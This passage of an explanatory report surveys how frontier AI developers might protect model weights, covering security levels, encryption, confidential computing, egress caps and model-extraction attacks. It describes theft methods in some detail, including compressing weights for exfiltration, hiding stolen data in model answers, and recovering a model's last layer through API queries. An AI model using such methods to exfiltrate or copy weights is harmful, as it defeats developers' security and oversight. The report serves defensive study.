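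The draft also makes it difficult to train one model across several data centres. It forbids network links between enclaves, so anything too large for the cap on outgoing data must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could exchange results by drive once a day, but concede that such training may not be feasible.

Governments have long experience with secret facilities, but Thiergart argues that AI companies can't simply copy their methods. Many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, American clearances take too long, and strict compartmentalisation would slow research too much. Few engineers would move to the desert to be near a data centre. The draft partly solves this last problem by allowing secure offices in places such as San Francisco, linked to the data centres by encrypted lines. It doesn't settle whether these links can withstand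 attacks by the strongest states.

### Why supporters want to start early

The Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to work under SL5 rules today. Much of the preparation has to start before that decision. Chip designers have to include security features before a chip goes into production, so a developer that asks for them once the chips are on sale will have to wait for a later generation. Shielded buildings also take years to plan and build.

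The draft predicts that SL5 will be needed when a developer comes close to automating AI research, and cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If RAND's five-year example is about right, work that began in 2024 would finish around 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that SL5 will probably come too late on the default path. The Task Force is already prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to *Guy*, a profile of one of its engineers on the website of MATS, a research training programme.

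Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market pressure may not be enough to produce the rest. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or corrupts its model, and it falls behind rivals if it alone pays for strong security. Nevo therefore wants the US government to lead. The government would first pay for small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them, where engineers could test the technology. These facilities could also protect a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow, owned by the government and run with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

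Nevo argues that developing the tools need not slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them until the danger justifies it. But somebody must pay for special chips and buildings before knowing whether anyone will need them. The case for the pilots is stronger than for full-scale sites, because the pilots cost far less and would show which parts of SL5 work.

### Could SL5 stop the strongest states?

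RAND's experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states. The sceptics have good reasons, since an OC5 team can try many routes at once and a company can't lock away weights it uses every day. A company might also find SL5 too burdensome, adopt weaker measures, and call them SL5.

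RAND accepts part of this in its definitions. It describes a system at each lower level as "likely" to stop its attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. Thiergart also accepts that success is uncertain, but argues that defenders can at least make an attack much more expensive. That would help even if the sceptics are right about the few operations a state cares about most, because states run far more standard operations than top-priority ones, and SL5 measures that fail against an OC5 team may still stop an OC4 team.

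Testing could narrow the disagreement, but private testers can't do everything an intelligence agency can. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, break-ins and insiders' logins. A successful attack would clearly show that a facility falls short of SL5, but a failed one would be weaker evidence that it meets the standard, since a foreign state might spend years on an attempt. Without such tests, nobody can say how much more protection SL5 gives than SL4.

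### Compliance without protection

A company can follow a written security rule and still leave its model weights easy to steal. For example, it could satisfy AC-3(2) on paper by requiring two approvals for a single command that nobody uses. RAND acknowledges that a very prescriptive framework can distract a company from its own weaknesses, but defends its choice because a company can follow every instruction in a very flexible one and still be insecure.

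Strong defences in one place also don't make up for a gap in another. Excellent software security won't protect the weights if a less protected copy exists elsewhere, and training routinely produces such copies. Developers save checkpoints, or snapshots of the model, so that they can resume a long training run after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model and that existing standards don't protect checkpoints well enough. A company could pass an audit against those standards and still have checkpoints that are easy to steal.

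The best safeguard against empty paperwork is to test the defences. At SL4, RAND expects a company to try to steal its own weights, both by hand and with automated tools. If the testers succeed, the defences have failed, even if the paperwork is complete.

The levels also have no independent assessor. RAND says its 2024 benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and should inform security teams' decisions without replacing them. A company that claims to be at SL3 may therefore be relying on its own assessment. Even in the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager approves the secure rooms. RAND argues that the benchmarks are still useful as a common yardstick because they can reveal whether a company consistently falls short of what experts expect at a given level.

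Enforcing the five security levels would require institutions that the framework does not provide. In a separate report, RAND examined how regulators get nuclear, chemical and health-care organisations to follow security standards, and what the US government and AI developers could learn from them. NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI systems, including their weights, and has drafted guidance on AI data centres. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that regulators have often come to expect compliance with NIST's publications.

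RAND also leaves open which level a particular model needs, so a company could meet every SL3 control for a model that needed SL4. It says the choice depends on what the model can do, whether those abilities threaten national security, and whether similar ones are available elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took the same approach when they extended the security levels to algorithmic insights. They described what each of five levels would require and let organisations decide which insights to protect.

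## Restricting access to the weights

Training, studying or using a model requires a machine that can read its weights. Access controls limit which people and programs can read the weights, and encryption makes a copy useless to anyone without the key. The people and machines a developer has to trust change as the weights move from training to use.

| Stage | Where the weights are | Who or what can read them | Main controls |
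|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Memory of thousands of chips | The training program, engineers who can change it, the cluster's administrators | Least privilege, separation of duties |
| Storage | Checkpoints and the finished file | Any account with access to both the file and its key | Few copies, encryption at rest, approval by two people |
| Research and testing | Machines set aside for experiments | Researchers and their tools, unless an interface stands between | Hardened interfaces, logging |
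| Transfer | Network links | The machines at either end | Encryption in transit |
| Serving users | Memory of many servers, often in another company's data centre | The serving program, the servers' administrators, perhaps the data centre's staff | Confidential computing |

*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes weights as more exposed during serving than during training. Developers usually train on a few closely managed clusters, where the weights change constantly. When they serve a model, the same weights stay in memory for long periods on rented machines in many places. The changes during training offer only modest protection, though, because a checkpoint from the last days of a run can be nearly as capable as the finished model.

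### Controlling people and programs

Central storage and a list of every copy leave a company fewer places to guard, but they fail when a copy is missing from the list. Backups, compressed versions and variants trained for a particular customer all contain most of what a thief wants, and an engineer in a hurry may make one without thinking of it as a copy of the weights. Nor can a company that serves many users keep the number of working copies small. If it runs a model on 100,000 chips and each copy takes 16 of them, it has thousands of copies in memory at once:

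100,000 chips ÷ 16 chips per copy = 6,250 copies

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its work requires. The serving program needs to read the weights, but the engineer who designs the chat window doesn't. Permissions pile up as people change teams, because removing one might break something and leaving it causes no visible trouble. Indirect access is easier to overlook. An engineer who can't open the weight file but can change the serving program without anyone checking the change could add a few lines that send the file elsewhere.

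The same goes for AI agents that write and run code, which may have the permissions of whoever started them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank the field's most important tasks, and better permission rules for AI agents came third.

Separation of duties splits a risky task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, one engineer writes a change to the serving program and another approves it, or the person who runs the storage system has no access to the encryption keys. This separation fails if one administrator can assign every role, including both roles in a divided task. Companies also keep emergency accounts that bypass the usual rules so that engineers can repair an outage at night, but an attacker who takes over one of these accounts can bypass the same rules.

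Two-person approval applies this idea to a single action, such as exporting a checkpoint. The two people can collude, but inattention may be more common. Someone who receives forty requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, will soon approve them without reading them. An approver who sees only a job number can't tell that the job copies a file. The control works best when requests are rare and the screen clearly shows what will be exported and where.

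A hardened interface lets researchers use a model without holding a copy. They send a prompt, a set of training examples or a request for a measurement to a service that has the weights, and the service returns only the result. This suits most work because, as RAND notes, most uses of the weights don't require free access to all of them. Researchers who study a model's internal workings are harder to accommodate, since they may want to look at the weights themselves. Suppose the interface lets them fetch any one-megabyte piece. A thief could then collect a two-terabyte model piece by piece:

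2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per request = 2,000,000 requests

At one request per second, that takes 23 days. The service therefore has to limit the total each person receives as well as the size of each reply. The service is also a target, because it can read everything, and every new feature adds code that may contain a flaw.

Logs record who opened which file and when. They are useful only if someone reads them and the people they cover can't edit them, so a separate team should run the system that stores them. Even a good log may reveal a theft only afterwards, when nobody can get the stolen copy back. Theft by someone with a legitimate reason to open the files can also look like ordinary work. Linwei Ding, for example, uploaded Google's files for almost a year.

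An insider-threat programme combines logs with other signs, such as an undeclared second job or a burst of downloads before a resignation. Its main difficulty is that thieves are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people have access and one is a thief, and that the programme flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest staff. These numbers are invented, and generous to the programme. The chance that a flagged person is the thief is still only about 8%:

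(1 × 0.9) ÷ (1 × 0.9 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08

Investigators have to look more closely at a flag before accusing anyone, because most of the people flagged are honest.

### Encryption and its gap

Encryption at rest scrambles the stored file with a key, typically 32 bytes long. Someone who steals a drive or a backup can't read it without the key, so the company has to keep 32 bytes secret instead of two terabytes. According to IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024), the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised organisations in April 2024 to encrypt model weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a sealed device of the kind banks use. The module doesn't protect the weights if an attacker takes over an account authorised to use it to decrypt the file, because it can't distinguish a hijacked serving program from a genuine one.

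Encryption in transit protects the weights as they cross a network. The sending and receiving machines first use public-key cryptography, which works even if someone is listening, to agree on a secret key. They then use that key to scramble the data. Someone who taps the cable can't read the data, but both machines can.

Encrypting the weights while they are in use is much harder. To produce a token, the processor has to multiply by the actual weights, and multiplying by scrambled ones gives nonsense. Mathematicians have found ways to calculate with encrypted numbers, but these are far too slow for a frontier model. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which must read the weights from memory repeatedly at great speed. Jain and colleagues say that keeping the weights encrypted in that memory and decrypting each one just before use would slow every read too much. The weights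 therefore stay readable in GPU memory for as long as the model is in service.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing accepts that the chip needs readable weights and tries to keep everyone else out, including the people who administer the machine. It depends on attestation, a procedure by which hardware proves which software it is running. A typical sequence is:

1. The chip's maker builds a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate with which others can check its signatures.
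2. When the server starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The developer's key server sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the fingerprint, which shows that the report is fresh and not a recording of an old one.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software. If both are in order, it releases the key to the weights, encrypted so that only the approved software can use it.
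5. That software decrypts the weights in a protected area of the server and sends them over an encrypted link to the GPU, which blocks outside attempts to read its memory.
6. Users' requests arrive encrypted, and the software encrypts the answers before they leave.

The server's main processor and its GPUs must both pass these checks. If an administrator installs altered software to copy the weights, the fingerprint no longer matches and the key server withholds the key.

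Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved program has a flaw, every server running it will pass the check, and anyone who finds the flaw could exploit it. The weights are also readable in GPU memory, and Jain and colleagues warn that an attacker who probes the hardware or bypasses the GPU's built-in software could still recover them.

The protection also covers only equipment that supports it. According to Jain and colleagues, the largest protected group of NVIDIA chips fills one rack. Traffic between racks crosses ordinary networks without this protection, and a single machine that lacks it breaks the guarantee for the whole group.

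Gekker and colleagues point out that even the most advanced systems depend on dozens of components, and that compromising any one of them could expose the weights. They find a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services. Chips from different makers share no attestation standard, and security staff have trouble investigating incidents inside an area built to keep them out. Most work so far also concerns serving models, although training exposes equally sensitive material.

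Jain and colleagues put the added delay at about 10–20%, citing two earlier studies, one of them on NVIDIA's H100 chip. If a 15% delay meant 15% more computing time per answer, a company with 100,000 chips would need another 15,000 to serve the same users. The H100 is no longer NVIDIA's newest chip, so the 10–20% estimate may not hold for current ones. Gekker and colleagues say better measurements across different chips and models are still needed.

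Jain and colleagues say that most models run without confidential computing today. That may change, because it lets customers use attestation to check that the AI company's own staff can't read their data, and most security measures have no such selling point. Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring confidential computing into everyday service, as are Amazon and Anthropic.

### CloakLM

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to protect weights that sit in memory in readable form. It leaves the weights unchanged but hides how they fit together, and it needs no special hardware.

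In one threat model, a developer rents servers in someone else's data centre and can trust the software on them. The attacker controls another machine or GPU on the same network, or has attached a device to the wiring inside the server. The attacker can copy raw memory or intercept traffic, but doesn't know which bytes belong to which part of the model. Normally a thief doesn't need to know this, because serving software stores the weights in long unbroken stretches and in a predictable order.

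CloakLM loads the model's layers in a random sequence, scatters each layer across memory in two-megabyte pages, and fills spare capacity on the link between the main processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic. The server keeps a map of where the pages are, so the model works as before.

To test it, Jain and colleagues copied a GPU's memory and tried different arrangements of the pieces until the rebuilt model gave a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With it, even 64 megabytes was out of reach in that time. The reason is the number of possible arrangements:

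64 megabytes ÷ 2 megabytes per page = 32 pages

32 × 31 × 30 × … × 1 ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ arrangements

This defeats blind guessing, but an attacker might be able to tell from the pages' contents which ones belong together. They would then have far fewer arrangements to try, and they could work on the stolen copy for months. Jain and colleagues want rebuilding a model to cost more than training an equivalent one, and an eight-hour test can't establish that.

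CloakLM adds little overhead. In tests, it caused no measurable delay in answers as long as the pages moved only occasionally, about once every 1,500 steps of the model. Loading took 9 to 36 seconds longer, depending on the model, and each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The meaningless traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which helps only if someone notices the theft in that time.

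The largest model in the tests had 30 billion weights, about 3% of a trillion. Jain and colleagues also simulated intercepting traffic in software, because the real attack needs custom equipment. They used a small classifier rather than a language model. The accuracy of the stolen copy fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than random guessing between the classifier's two answers.

A more basic limit is that CloakLM can't stop anyone who controls the server's operating system, because that person can read the map. It therefore doesn't protect against a corrupt administrator or a hijacked administrator account, threats that confidential computing is meant to handle. It is best seen as a low-overhead extra defence against other tenants in a shared data centre.

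### A sealed device for the weights

Gekker and colleagues build on RAND's 2024 idea of a sealed device for the weights. Their "secure weight module" is a tamper-resistant enclosure that would hold the weights and also do all the calculations with them. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, only circuits that run the model and return its answers. The developer would write the weights once into a dedicated section of memory with no path out. An independent monitor would look for invalid operations, and the device would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it.

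Because the module would have so few functions, there would be far fewer ways to attack it than an ordinary server. Engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that parts of the design are secure, which is probably impractical for a standard GPU with billions of transistors.

The module would be hard to build. Today's sealed devices contain fairly simple chips for handling keys, but this one needs the equivalent of a full GPU. A trillion-weight model would need about a dozen modules if each had as much memory as a current chip, and the modules would have to exchange data securely. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that developing tamper resistance against states would alone take 18 months to four years, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production. They suggest keeping the performance loss below 10%.

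Open questions include who should create and hold the module's keys, which the chip maker does in today's confidential computing, and how engineers can update the device without invalidating its attestation. Even a perfect module would send out the model's answers, which a rival could use to train an imitation.

The experts ranked confidential computing fourth and the module eighth in importance. Neither reached the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a ranking that also reflected difficulty and how much others were already doing. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers. The conflicts of interest they disclose mainly concern those services, not hardware.

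### The December 2026 warnings about encryption

On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned of a "significant threat" to encryption and urged operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which aims to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA had in mind progress in quantum computing as well as the AI companies' discoveries. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the threat was not immediate and widespread. The two statements are compatible because the NSA was mainly concerned with equipment that will stay in use for years.

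The joint statement doesn't name the affected cryptography, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Anthropic made one result public on 30 November, a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, one for agreeing on keys and one for digital signatures. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers judged that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. More results may follow. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes the head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, as saying he had received a briefing whose details he couldn't yet share. Any judgement about which protections are at risk is therefore provisional.

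Encryption in transit is the most exposed, because machines usually agree on its keys by public-key methods, and a large quantum computer could break the older ones. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the NSA told operators to adopt TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic, with approved settings. The agency also warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A spy could record a model's encrypted weights on their way to a data centre and try to decrypt them later. But weights lose value as better models appear, so a long wait would reduce their value more than that of, say, the names of secret agents.

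Quantum computers are much less of a threat to stored weights, because companies normally encrypt large files with a symmetric method, which uses the same key to scramble and unscramble the data. The most common symmetric method is AES. In July 2026 Anthropic reported an improved attack on a weakened version of AES that did not affect systems in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). If the company protects the file's key with an older public-key method, the key is more likely to be the weak point than the file's encryption.

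Confidential computing may have the most lasting problem, because attestation relies on digital signatures. Someone who could forge a chip's signature could pass off an ordinary computer as a protected one, and the key server would send it the key to the weights. Replacing the signature method may mean replacing the chip. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports the NSA's warning that the signatures on built-in software, and the hardware that a device's other security checks depend on, can be difficult to update during the device's lifetime. The designers of a secure weight module still have time to allow for this. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA advises buyers to check that systems have enough processing power and memory for future methods.

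The remaining protections depend much less on this mathematics. CloakLM's shuffling doesn't use public-key cryptography. Keeping few copies, narrowing an interface and asking a second person for approval would still work. However, staff often log in and approve requests with digital signatures, which the company would have to replace.

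## Limiting how fast data can leave

An attacker who gets past the access controls and can read the weights still has to move them to another machine. An egress limit slows this by capping how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre over the network, no attack can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way.

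### Why size helps the defender

A password or a customer list is small enough to slip out in seconds under almost any cap. The weights of a frontier model are not. The time a thief needs is:

time = file size ÷ (compression factor × outgoing rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it, and the outgoing rate is how much of the connection the thief can use. The 2-terabyte model from the first section is 16 trillion bits. Without compression, it takes this long to send at 1 gigabit and at 10 megabits per second:

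16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1,600,000 seconds ≈ 18.5 days

The extra time gives the security staff a chance to notice. Suppose they have a 5% chance of spotting the theft on any given day, which is an invented figure. They would catch about 1% of the 4.4-hour thefts and 61% of the 18.5-day ones:

1 − 0.95¹⁸·⁵ ≈ 0.61

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thefts by what the defender can do. The fastest thefts finish before anyone can react. If a theft takes days or weeks, staff can investigate and cut the connection. If it takes many months, the model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

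An attacker who has taken over an administrator's account can raise a software limit on outgoing data. The hardware cap in the SL5 draft avoids this weakness, but Thiergart and colleagues note that it works only if the weights are much larger than everything the model legitimately has to send out.

### How far a thief can shrink the file

A thief can recover some of the time lost to the cap by compressing the weights before sending them out. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but their compressed versions have to answer quickly. A thief can accept a version that doesn't work at all until it has been decompressed and further training has repaired the damage. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how small the weights could get under this looser requirement. They compressed two open models from Alibaba and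 measured the models' remaining ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 11 | 48.5% |

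The smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, shrank about 14-fold (Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold) and lost only 1.6 points. The repair took a billion tokens of training, roughly 0.01% of what Alibaba had used to train the model. However, the exam score doesn't reflect all the damage. On ordinary web text, the compressed model typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original.

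The larger model lost far more, but it also got only 50 million tokens of repair training, so the comparison can't show whether larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect they are easier to compress, because the compressed weights of larger models stayed closer to the originals. On that measure, they suggest that Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, might shrink 160-fold, but they didn't test whether it would still work. Nobody has shown what compression does to a trillion-weight model, which is more than 600 times the size of the model used for the 14-fold figure.

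If that figure did carry over, the defender would have much less time:

| Outgoing rate | Full file | 14 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 19 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 32 hours |

With the same 5% daily chance of detection, the security staff would now catch about 7% of thefts under the stricter cap, down from 61%. To make a theft take 18.5 days again, they would have to lower the cap to about 0.7 megabits per second. The 14-fold reduction assumes that the developer stores two bytes per weight. If it stores one, the original file is half as large, and reaching the same final size takes only a sevenfold reduction.

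Brown and colleagues also modelled a more constrained theft. Their attacker has broken into the servers that run a model, but the company inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide the stolen data inside ordinary answers to accounts they control. The time this takes depends on the size of the weights, how much data each account receives, how many accounts there are, and what share of an answer can carry hidden data. They assumed a model with 1.8 trillion weights, 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of 10%.

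Under those assumptions, stealing the full file would take about 6,000 days if users receive only text, or 188 days if the file is compressed 32-fold. If the average user also gets one image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and less than four with it. Brown and colleagues put the chance of detection at 0.1% per day. At that rate, compression raises the chance that the text-only theft succeeds from well under 1% to about 83%.

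These results are best read as a warning about the size of the effect. The smaller model lost eight points at 28-fold compression, so a thief who used 32-fold compression would probably get a noticeably worse model. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that they kept the daily chance of detection fixed, although a busier attacker should be easier to notice.

They then tried to make the weights themselves harder to steal. Extra training made a model only about 3–10% harder to compress. Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found a way to realign the pieces and easily recovered one layer, but recovering a whole model proved much harder.

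They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is far less than the billion tokens used to repair the compressed model, and they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A watermark can't stop a theft, but it could help a company find out which server leaked the weights if they turn up in public. It wouldn't help if a state kept its stolen copy private.

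### Setting a cap for a busy service

A strict cap would be easy to set if the model had no customers. For a large service, a rough estimate is possible from the assumptions of Brown and colleagues, who take 100 million daily users and ten pages of text for each:

100,000,000 users × 240,000 bits = 24,000,000,000,000 bits = 3 terabytes per day

The weights of their model take up 3.6 terabytes, so the service sends out that much data about every 29 hours. That is an average of 278 megabits per second, and the cap would have to be higher for the busiest hours. Even at the average rate, a thief using the whole connection could take the 2-terabyte model in 16 hours, or in just over an hour after 14-fold compression. With one image per user, daily traffic rises to 153 terabytes. Traffic varies between companies, but a service on this scale can't use a cap of 10 megabits per second.

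A thief who used the whole allowance would leave none for customers, whose complaints would soon alert the company, so a careful thief would use only a small part of it. The company can also give each data centre its own cap. If ten sites share the text traffic equally, each needs only 0.3 terabytes a day, and a thief at one site would need more than six days to take 2 terabytes. This doesn't help if the attacker has broken into all ten sites and takes a different tenth of the file from each.

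A company could instead send less data per answer. Text compresses very well if both ends have a copy of the same small language model, because the sender only has to transmit what the model fails to predict. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg and colleagues shrank chatbot conversations this way to less than a tenth of their size without losing a word. That would cut 3 terabytes a day to less than 300 gigabytes. But both copies have to make exactly the same predictions, and small numerical differences between machines can garble the rest of a message.

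Their most extreme proposal keeps the strongest model behind a very low cap on outgoing data and lets it answer only yes or no. A weaker model outside drafts a reply, asks ten questions about it and then revises it. With Claude Haiku asking and Claude Opus answering, this fixed 7–38% of the harder problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve. But Haiku did nearly as well on most tests when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from Haiku checking its own work. Opus had also been given the correct answers, which it wouldn't have in normal use. The experiment shows that an exchange can need very little data, but it doesn't yet show that customers would get the benefit of the stronger model.

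A company can also slow a theft by checking the model's answers, which leaves less room to hide data in them. A model picks each token partly at random, but if the company records the random numbers, a second server can repeat the calculation and should get almost the same text. In *Verifying LLM Inference*, Rinberg and colleagues propose doing this for a random sample of answers on an isolated server. In their tests on models with up to 30 billion weights, the best result left an attacker less than 0.5% of the traffic to hide data in. For a 1-terabyte model that sends out a terabyte a day, a theft would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Compressing the weights 14-fold would reduce that to about two weeks, which is still long enough for staff to investigate. The method works only if the attacker cannot tamper with the second server or the records, or predict which answers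 the server will check.

### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced egress limits around the systems that hold its weights, as part of a stricter security standard for Claude Opus 4. Its systems can block traffic when unusual use of the connection suggests a theft. The company did not say what the limit was; publishing a figure would have told attackers how slowly they needed to work. It described the controls as preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker who had broken in would find it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed.

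Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the full account of these measures, describes the egress limits as experimental, whereas many of the company's other new controls followed established practice elsewhere. Setting the limits helped Anthropic detect and respond to intrusions even before the limits were low enough to stop a theft, because the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. The Level 3 standard as a whole was aimed at criminals and other non-state attackers. It did not cover states that target the company specifically or insiders who can get access to the weights.

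Anthropic also saw the limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. In a May 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much they would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether the answers from its live service come from a particular set of weights, much as Rinberg and colleagues had proposed. Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, co-wrote both of their papers. The updates don't give the current limits on outgoing traffic, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

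### What a cap can't stop

A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying data out on a drive. If an employee copies 2 terabytes and walks out within an hour, the data has left at an average of 4.4 gigabits per second, far faster than either cap in the example. Brown and colleagues and Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft from their calculations. Only searches, locked equipment and rules against working alone can address it.

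Authorised transfers are also a problem because they can be as large as a theft. A company that trains a model in one place and serves it in another has to send the weights between them, so someone has to be able to lift or bypass the cap. An attacker who can imitate such a transfer, or change its destination, gets the full speed of the connection. The SL5 draft prescribes encrypted drives for these transfers, which keeps the network limit intact, but the company then has to guard the drives. Once the weights arrive, they are only as safe as the new site, as the Mistral leak showed.

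Small secrets can pass through almost any cap. At 10 megabits per second, a megabyte of source code takes less than a second to send, and a short description of a new training method takes even less. A thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the 32-byte key, which no workable cap would stop. The cap must also let through the model's answers, since customers pay for them, and a rival can collect those without breaking in.

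## Copying a model through its public interface

Anyone with an account can collect a model's answers. Parameter extraction uses those answers to work out the model's weights, while adversarial distillation uses them to train another model. Extraction has recovered only a small part of any large model. Distillation has become a major point of dispute between the United States and China.

### Recovering one layer

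In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the last layer of two OpenAI models by querying them as customers do. Just before a model outputs a token, it converts the text so far into a hidden list of numbers, usually a few thousand. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights to score every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose the hidden list has only two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the vocabulary has three tokens, with scores *a*, *b* and 2*a* + *b*. Three prompts might produce the scores (1, 2, 4), (3, 1, 7) and (4, 3, 11). An attacker who sees only these scores can work out that the third score is always twice the first plus the second. Two numbers are therefore enough to produce all three scores, so the attacker learns the length of the hidden list. The attacker also learns something about the weights from the rule.

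The same holds for real models. If the hidden list has 2,048 numbers, every new set of scores is a combination of earlier ones after 2,048 sufficiently different answers. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds the length of the hidden list, called the model's width, and a version of the table. It can't find the exact table because other tables, paired with suitably altered hidden lists, give identical scores.

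OpenAI's interface didn't show all the scores. It gave probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token they chose. Carlini and colleagues pushed four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token, and subtracted the increase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one full set of scores takes about 25,000 queries this way. The cost was still low:

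| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the tests and confirmed the widths. The team kept the GPT-3.5 widths secret at OpenAI's request and did not extract that model's last layer.

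The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model on which the team also tested the method, it makes up about 0.4% of the weights:

32,000 tokens × 8,192 numbers ≈ 262 million weights

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The available defences all took something away from customers. Removing the score adjustments would have stopped some people from using them to control a model's wording. Forbidding customers to combine adjustments with reported probabilities only makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Adding noise to the scores can make the model less useful.

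Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach a second layer. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that a better method would not solve the problem, because much of the information never reaches the output. In a small artificial model, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one table of the layer below without affecting any answer, so no number of queries could reveal those weights. Khilar has not proved that the same limit applies to realistic models, but nobody has yet extended the attack beyond the last layer.

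### How a student learns from a teacher

A rival doesn't need the exact weights if it can train its own model to do the same work. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The student's developer sends the teacher prompts that call for a particular skill, such as repairing faulty code, and saves the answers. The developer can run the code to find and discard bad answers, then train the student to predict the remaining ones token by token, as with any other training text.

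Copying a model this way takes little data compared with the rest of training. Assuming an illustrative average of 1,000 tokens per answer, 16 million answers would contain 16 billion tokens, whereas frontier models train on trillions. At about four bytes per token, the answers would fill 64 gigabytes, or about 3% of the size of the two-terabyte weight file in the earlier example.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Adversarial Distillation* (23 February 2026) distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. A company may distil its own models, or an open model whose licence allows it. Adversarial distillation often involves covert or indirect access and a breach of the provider's terms. A developer distilling its own model can also train the student model on the teacher model's internal calculations, while an outsider has only the outputs.

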